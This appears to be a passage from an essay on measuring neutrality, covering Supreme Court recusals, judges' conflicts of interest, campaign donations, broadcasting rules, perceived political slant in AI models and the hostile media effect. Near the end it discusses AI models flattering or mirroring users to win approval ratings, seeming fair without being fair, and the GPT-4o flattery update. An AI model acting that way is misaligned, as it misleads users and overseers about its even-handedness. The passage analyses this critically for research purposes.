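Recusal can also have unequal effects, because a tied vote on the US Supreme Court defeats the petitioner. Black and Epstein (2005), in *Recusals and the "Problem" of an Equally Divided Supreme Court*, measured how often recusals led to ties. They examined 6,815 cases that the Court decided after oral argument in its 1946 to 2003 terms, and excluded absences that they attributed to illness or to a justice joining the Court after the argument. In 599 cases, one justice's recusal made a tie possible. The remaining justices tied in 49 of those cases (8.2%) and were unanimous in 236.

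| Chief justice | Terms | Recusals that could have caused a tie | Ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinson | 1946–52 | 81 | 0 | 0% |
| Warren | 1953–68 | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Burger | 1969–85 | 225 | 21 | 9.3% |
| Rehnquist | 1986–2003 | 75 | 11 | 14.7% |

If a recusal doesn't affect the other justices' votes, it can change who wins only by causing a tie, so recusals changed the winner in at most 49 of the 599 cases, or about 8%. Independent, evenly balanced votes would produce ties in 27% of cases. The actual rate is far lower mainly because the justices agree so often.

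Black and Epstein expected about 114 ties, based on how often the Court decides a case by the narrowest possible majority, and thought 49 surprisingly few. Their estimate seems too high. When a justice drops out of a case that would have ended 5–4, the others tie only if that justice would have voted with the majority. If every justice is equally likely to withdraw, a tie follows five times in nine, and the expected number falls to about 63. The remaining shortfall of 14 could be partly chance.

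It could also be partly choice, because a justice who foresees a tie may decide to stay on the case. Hume (2014), in *Deciding Not to Decide*, studied when justices withdrew from cases between 1946 and 2010. They sat out about 2.1% of cases on average. The estimated chance of a recusal fell from 1.6% to 0.8% when lower courts had disagreed over the legal question, which suggests a close case. Justices fairly near the Court's ideological centre, whose votes were more likely to matter, also withdrew less often. But the justices did respond to the kinds of conflict the recusal statute covers. They withdrew more when businesses were parties, and much more in their first years on the Court, when their earlier jobs were most likely to create conflicts.

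The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers can see recusals but not the conflicts of interest that justices considered and dismissed. Hume controls for whether a business was a party, but the cases that divide lower courts may involve fewer conflicts of other kinds.

Recusals that a justice could hardly avoid provide a partial check. Sandra Day O'Connor, who owned shares in several large companies, withdrew from 41 cases, and seven of them ended in ties, twice the overall rate. This would fit with other justices avoiding recusal in close cases, but O'Connor was often the deciding vote, so her absence was unusually likely to produce a tie. Elena Kagan withdrew from a third of the Court's cases in her first year, largely because she had just been the government's chief advocate there, and Klepper (2013) counts only two ties in that year.

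If justices do withdraw more readily when their votes matter less, the results of recusal are closer to neutral. But the justices' conduct is less neutral, because their decision to abstain depends on how the vote is likely to go as well as on the conflict of interest.

### Judges with shares in a party or its industry

Researchers can examine how judges rule when they stay on a case despite a conflict of interest. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* compared the financial disclosures of about 700 federal judges from 2010 to 2018 with the dockets of civil courts. It found that 131 judges had overseen 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares, according to ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judges Failed to Recuse in Hundreds of Cases* quotes the newspaper's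 finding that about two-thirds of these judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their own or their family's financial interests.

The two-thirds figure has no baseline for comparison. It would be ordinary if large companies win 65% of contested motions before judges who own none of their shares, but if they win only 50%, the shares may well have mattered. Some judges also blamed their clerks or said that misspelt company names had got past the courts' conflict-checking software, and a judge who doesn't know about a holding can hardly be influenced by it.

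Chief Justice Roberts replied in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. He accepted that the judges had broken an ethics rule, but pointed out that 685 cases were less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in those years, and called this a 99.97% compliance rate. He added that 83 of the 131 judges had only one or two lapses and that the judges' actions were often routine docket management.

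The compliance rate is misleading because in most of the 2.5 million cases the judge presumably owned no shares in either party and had nothing to comply with. If judges had a disqualifying holding in 5,000 cases and withdrew from all but 685, their compliance rate would be 86%. A reply to Roberts in Bloomberg Law noted that the newspaper had also left out magistrate and bankruptcy judges, who face similar rules, so the number of lapses is probably higher.

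The newspaper's comparison is a good test of whether judges recused themselves when the law required it, and in 685 cases they did not. A judge who kept such a case broke the rule whether the ruling went for or against the company. Without a comparison group, the investigation can't show whether the judges treated the parties evenly.

*Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations* has better evidence on that question. Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov studied judges who owned shares in other companies in a litigant's industry. Owning such shares disqualifies a judge only if the case could substantially affect them. Courts assign federal district judges to cases at random, so judges with and without such shares should receive similar cases. When the judge had invested in a company's industry, the company won more often, the people suing it received less money and the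 case ended sooner.

Random assignment makes the cases comparable, but the judges may still differ in ways that affect their rulings. A judge who invests in oil companies may already think well of them, and might rule the same way after selling the shares. Knill and colleagues tried to address this by analysing large investments separately, and by distinguishing cases that affect a whole industry alike from those in which one company benefits when another loses. If their interpretation is right, a judge can fully comply with the recusal statute and still treat the parties unevenly.

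### Campaign money in state supreme courts

Many American states elect their supreme court justices, and those justices tend to favour the interests of their campaign donors. This doesn't prove that money changes decisions, because donors may support candidates who already agree with them. *Free to Judge Revisited* (Kang and Shepherd, 2026) distinguishes this explanation, selection, from bias, in which justices favour past donors because they will need money for the next election.

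Researchers can use mandatory retirement to test whether donations influence justices' votes or donors merely choose like-minded justices. Thirty-two states require judges to retire at a set age of 70 or older, so an older justice may serve a final term with no further campaign to pay for. If donors were only choosing like-minded justices, the link between money and votes should be as strong in that term as before. In an earlier book, Kang and Shepherd compared justices in their final terms with other elected justices and found that the link was half to two-thirds weaker. But justices near retirement may differ from the rest in ways that the researchers could not measure.

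The new study therefore follows 31 justices from their second-to-last term into their last. They became significantly less inclined to favour their contributors once they could no longer stand for re-election. Comparing each justice with their own earlier record removes the effect of lasting differences in character and ideology, but not of things that change over time, such as age or the mix of cases. The sample is also small. Still, it is hard to see why ageing would make a justice less favourable to donors in particular, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the need for money affects how justices vote.

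This is evidence about conduct, because a justice whose vote depends on the election calendar isn't applying one rule to both parties. The net effect on each side is a separate matter that depends on who gives how much to whom. If business groups and their opponents each financed the same number of justices, their influence could roughly cancel out over hundreds of cases, even though each litigant would still face a justice with a reason to favour one side.

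Judges could avoid the problem by withdrawing from cases that involve their donors. Thorley (2023), in *The Failure of Judicial Recusal and Disclosure Rules*, ran a field experiment to find out whether they do. He identified civil cases in Wisconsin and Texas in which a lawyer had given money to the judge's campaign, and randomly chose some of the judges to receive a letter pointing out the conflict and asking them to step aside. Judges rarely withdrew or disclosed the donation, and lawyers rarely asked them to withdraw. The experiment tests abstention and does not show whether the judges who stayed favoured the donors' clients.

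### Changes in broadcasting rules

The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the FCC's belief that the fairness doctrine had discouraged stations from covering controversy. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), they compared radio before and after the doctrine's repeal and found that news, talk and other informational formats grew from about 7% of AM stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995.

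The timing fits the FCC's theory, but listeners were also moving to FM for music, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a national talk show. The study measures how much stations discussed public affairs, not which side benefited. It can therefore test whether a rule of even treatment caused stations to abstain, but not whether the rule or its repeal affected the parties equally.

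Brazil's elections for state governor allowed a more direct comparison of two rules for dividing airtime. In the first round, candidates received free television time largely according to their coalitions' seats in the national legislature. The two who reached a run-off then received equal time. Bernardo da Silveira and João de Mello compared the same pairs of candidates across the two rounds in *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes* (2011). Candidates whose share of the airtime rose tended to gain votes relative to their opponents.

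An important confounder is that supporters of the eliminated candidates may switch to the candidate from the smaller coalition in a run-off for reasons unrelated to television. If the effect is real, switching between two rules that name no party can move votes from one candidate to another. The study can measure that movement, but which rule counts as outcome-neutral still depends on the baseline.

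### AI assistants in real elections

There is much less evidence about AI from actual elections. The Dutch audit of 2025 counted which parties chatbots recommended, and Anthropic's figures for the 2026 midterms describe what people asked Claude. Neither links an assistant's answers to how anyone voted. Comparing the votes of people who use assistants with those of people who don't would not isolate the assistants' effect, since the two groups probably already differed in age, education and politics.

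A sudden change in access would make a better comparison. If a developer stopped its assistant from answering election questions in some states a month before others, researchers could compare how opinion moved in the two groups of states. Google imposed a broader restriction of this kind on Gemini in 2024. But if few voters consult the assistant, ordinary differences between state campaigns would easily hide its effect on the overall result. Researchers would need to know which individuals had used the assistant, and most of that information belongs to the developers.

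Developers can already use their records to study conduct, as long as they don't infer bias from unequal totals. Suppose an assistant refuses 4% of political requests from conservatives and 1% of those from liberals. As with the Twitter suspensions, the two groups may have asked for different things. But a developer can swap the sides in the real requests and send them to the model again, which was impossible with Twitter's users. The gap comes from what people asked for if the model refuses the swapped versions just as often, and from the model if it answers them.

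## Surveys of perceived neutrality

Twitter would still have looked biased to many of the Trump supporters it suspended even if it had enforced one rule on everyone. Such perceptions matter because they change what an agent can achieve. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that a warning of political bias made ChatGPT worse at correcting mistaken beliefs. In one version of the warning, Republicans were told that the training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats were told that it contained a lot of right-leaning material.

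Recusal law, British broadcasting rules and Anthropic's constitution all refer to how a fair observer would see the agent. That observer is hypothetical and knows the relevant facts. A poll measures the opinions of real people, most of whom have not read the judgment, watched the programme or used the assistant. If a false rumour convinced 70% of the public that a judge had taken a bribe, she would do badly in a poll, but the fair observer would have no reason to doubt her. The poll would still be the better guide to whether people trusted the court.

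### Perceived slant in language models

Asking people whether AI is biased mostly measures its reputation. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead showed people AI answers without naming the models. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes how they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head and made 180,126 assessments of their slant, about 18 each.

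For 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The models of xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second largest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

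Democrats agreed about the direction, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But it concerns models from early 2025, which are now several generations old. A slanted answer is also different from uneven treatment of two users. One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model that tells everyone to abolish it has failed to abstain, but it might still write equally good essays for both sides on request. xAI's later model Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's paired-prompt test.

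The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. An Alibaba model originally answered that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model with the neutral instruction gave strong arguments from both sides and said that the states were divided. Respondents saw less slant in the neutral answers, thought they were better and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

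The neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Giving both sides' arguments makes an answer even-handed in a way that adding cautious words does not, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to perceived neutrality. Hall warns that users may see a correct answer as slanted, and says that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant.

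### Trust in chatbots on politics

Newer surveys have asked about trust in general and found low trust in AI. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,954 Americans in October 2025. Only 12% trusted chatbots for political information at least most of the time, compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. About one in ten people in every group trusted chatbots.

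AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 American adults in July and August, found that chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. Only 7% trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, and 71% trusted them only a little or not at all. In Britain, Ofcom's *News Report 2026* found that news from AI services had the second-lowest ratings for trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality, above news on social media and video-sharing platforms.

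These ratings are weak evidence of political bias because few of the people who gave them had used chatbots for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share using them for the midterm elections at 8%. Similarly, in Shin's survey, about two in ten people had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, and only a third of those had been looking for it.

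Another problem is that survey questions can combine accuracy with bias. In The Center Square's *Poll*, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Someone who thinks chatbots invent facts but are politically neutral would give the same answer as someone who thinks they are partisan. The lack of a party gap in Shin's survey suggests that general doubts about AI matter more than suspicion of its politics, although Republicans and Democrats could distrust it for different reasons.

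### The hostile media effect

People who feel strongly about a dispute often think that neutral coverage is biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985) demonstrated it with American television news about a 1982 massacre in Beirut, in which Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps after the Israeli army had moved into the area. Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed the same 36 minutes of coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed.

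| Judgement of the coverage | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues identified two mechanisms. Partisans believe that most of the evidence supports their side, so a report that gives both sides equal weight seems unfair to them. Opposing partisans also perceive or remember the report itself differently, as their counts of favourable and unfavourable references show. The two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences in perceived content, so both mechanisms appear to contribute.

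Within each partisan group, students who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. This is some evidence against the hope that informing people will make them more fair-minded. Knowledge may give partisans more examples of what a report left out.

The effect is not universal. Before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 voters, and 66% thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers tried to reproduce the effect with particular articles and failed, perhaps because few participants still felt strongly about the campaign.

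Scores of later experiments and surveys have found hostile media effects on other subjects, especially among people who are highly involved in an issue. The effect also depends on the apparent source. In a 2004 experiment by Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt, people with strong views on genetically modified food thought a text was biased against them when it appeared to be a newspaper article, but not a student's essay. One explanation is that people worry more about a text's effect on others when it has a large audience. If so, people are likely to suspect widely used assistants of bias too.

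Researchers also use the term "relative hostile media effect" for cases in which both sides agree on the direction of a bias but disagree about its size. The study of 24 models fits this pattern, since Republicans and Democrats both saw a left lean but Republicans saw a larger one. Under the strict version of the effect, Democrats would have seen a right lean.

### Complaints from both sides

Scientific American's *Why Is the Media Biased against Us, Not Them?* describes journalists covering a conflict in Gaza who received "a deluge of complaints" however hard they tried to be fair. The hostile media effect makes anger from both sides an unreliable sign of good coverage, although editors in this position sometimes argue that it means they must be doing something right.

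Let s be the true slant of a programme, with positive numbers favouring A, negative numbers favouring B and zero meaning that it favours neither. Suppose that partisans perceive the programme as h points more hostile to their side than it is. A's supporters then perceive a slant of s − h and B's supporters a slant of s + h. Both groups will think the programme is against them whenever

−h < s < h.

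If partisans' distortion, h, is 3 points and the programme leans 2 points towards A, A's supporters perceive a 1-point slant towards B, and B's supporters perceive a 5-point slant towards A. Both groups complain, but only B's supporters are right about the direction. Both sides may therefore complain about a programme with any slant smaller than h, and h may be large.

Averaging the two groups' perceptions recovers the true slant only if both groups distort it equally. In the Beirut study, the two partisan ratings average 4.8, almost exactly fair, but the neutral students' ratings averaged 3.8, which implies some bias against Israel. The neutral students are also an imperfect standard, because those who knew less about the conflict mostly agreed with the pro-Israeli group, while the more knowledgeable ones were midway between the partisans.

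Both sides can also be right when they complain of bias. An assistant might refuse to defend A's tax plan while defending B's, and refuse to defend B's immigration plan while defending A's. It would fail the swap test on both subjects, and an editor who took the matching complaints as evidence of neutrality would miss both faults.

The number of complaints is no better as evidence. Satisfied viewers seldom write in, and Vallone and colleagues point out that some partisans complain to get more favourable treatment in future. A well-organised campaign can also generate far more complaints about a fair programme than an unfair programme receives. Regulators and developers can still use complaints as leads, because each one may identify an answer or a broadcast worth checking.

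### Public ratings of the BBC and the Supreme Court

RadioToday's *Ofcom warns BBC over trust and major savings* reported in November 2026 that 54% of BBC news audiences rated it highly for impartiality, 65% for accuracy and 63% for trustworthiness. At least 11% of the audience must therefore have rated the BBC highly for accuracy but not for impartiality, so people distinguish between the two. The 54% figure doesn't show whether the other 46% think the BBC leans left, leans right or is only average for impartiality.

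In May 2025, before the BBC's crisis over the edited Trump speech, Ofcom found that 70% of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy and 68% for trust. The difference between those figures and the ones above is not a reliable measure of the damage the crisis did, because regular television viewers are a narrower group than all users of BBC news and may always have been more favourable.

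Opinion of the US Supreme Court depends much more on party. In a Gallup poll in July 2025, 75% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats approved of the way the Court was doing its job. In a Gallup poll ten years earlier, just after the Court had upheld same-sex marriage and a central part of President Obama's health law, 18% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats approved.

In between, President Trump had appointed three justices, so the reversal could reflect a change in how the Court treats the parties, or simply people's approval of rulings they like. An impartial court applying laws that favoured one party could get the same ratings as a partisan court. Pollsters would learn more about perceived neutrality if they asked whether the justices would have ruled the same way with the parties' positions swapped, though respondents would still have to guess.

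Trust in information from federal agencies has reversed in a similar way. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least a moderate amount of trust in it fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. The presidency changed hands in between. The agencies' conduct may also have changed, but such large shifts in opposite directions suggest that many people were judging who was in charge.

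### Surveys as tests and as training targets

Surveys can reliably detect distrust, differences between groups and changes over time if pollsters ask comparable people the same question each time. Blind comparisons, such as the study of 24 models, can also reveal a slant in wording missed by both a developer and its automated grader. Neither method can establish how a model responds to requests that respondents never see, or how its answers affect votes.

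Researchers could better approximate the informed observer's judgment by showing each respondent both answers from a paired-prompt test, without naming the model, and asking whether the two users got equally good help. This would expose one-sided refusals, which can look neutral when respondents see only one answer.

Hall suggests that companies could measure users' perceptions and use the results to adjust their models. This could correct slants that developers have overlooked, but training models for approval is risky because a model can earn approval by seeming fair without being fair. For example, an answer might contain a promise of "careful consideration" for both candidates but then give five checkable facts in A's favour and two in B's, when the record contained five for each. Raters who noticed only the tone would reward it. If the model did this whichever candidate the user asked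 about first, it would fail the swap test, and its answers could also win votes for A.

A model can also win approval by mirroring its users. Suppose 60% of each candidate's supporters consider an even-handed answer fair, but 80% consider an answer fair if it dwells on their own candidate's strengths. Training on approval would favour the second kind of answer, and the developer's survey would then show equally high ratings from both parties even though they were getting different answers. If 600,000 users supported A and 400,000 supported B, and the flattering answers brought an extra 1% of each group to the polls, A would gain 6,000 votes and B 4,000. The model would score well for perceived neutrality but fail uniform neutrality and outcome neutrality.

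Some evidence suggests these concerns are realistic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 American users just before the midterms. Each user asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and off. According to two AI judges, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

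The shift is small, and the test doesn't show that training on approval caused it, since a model might use stored information to make an answer relevant. A developer that trains on approval could still guard against mirroring by having supporters of each party rate the answers given to supporters of the other.
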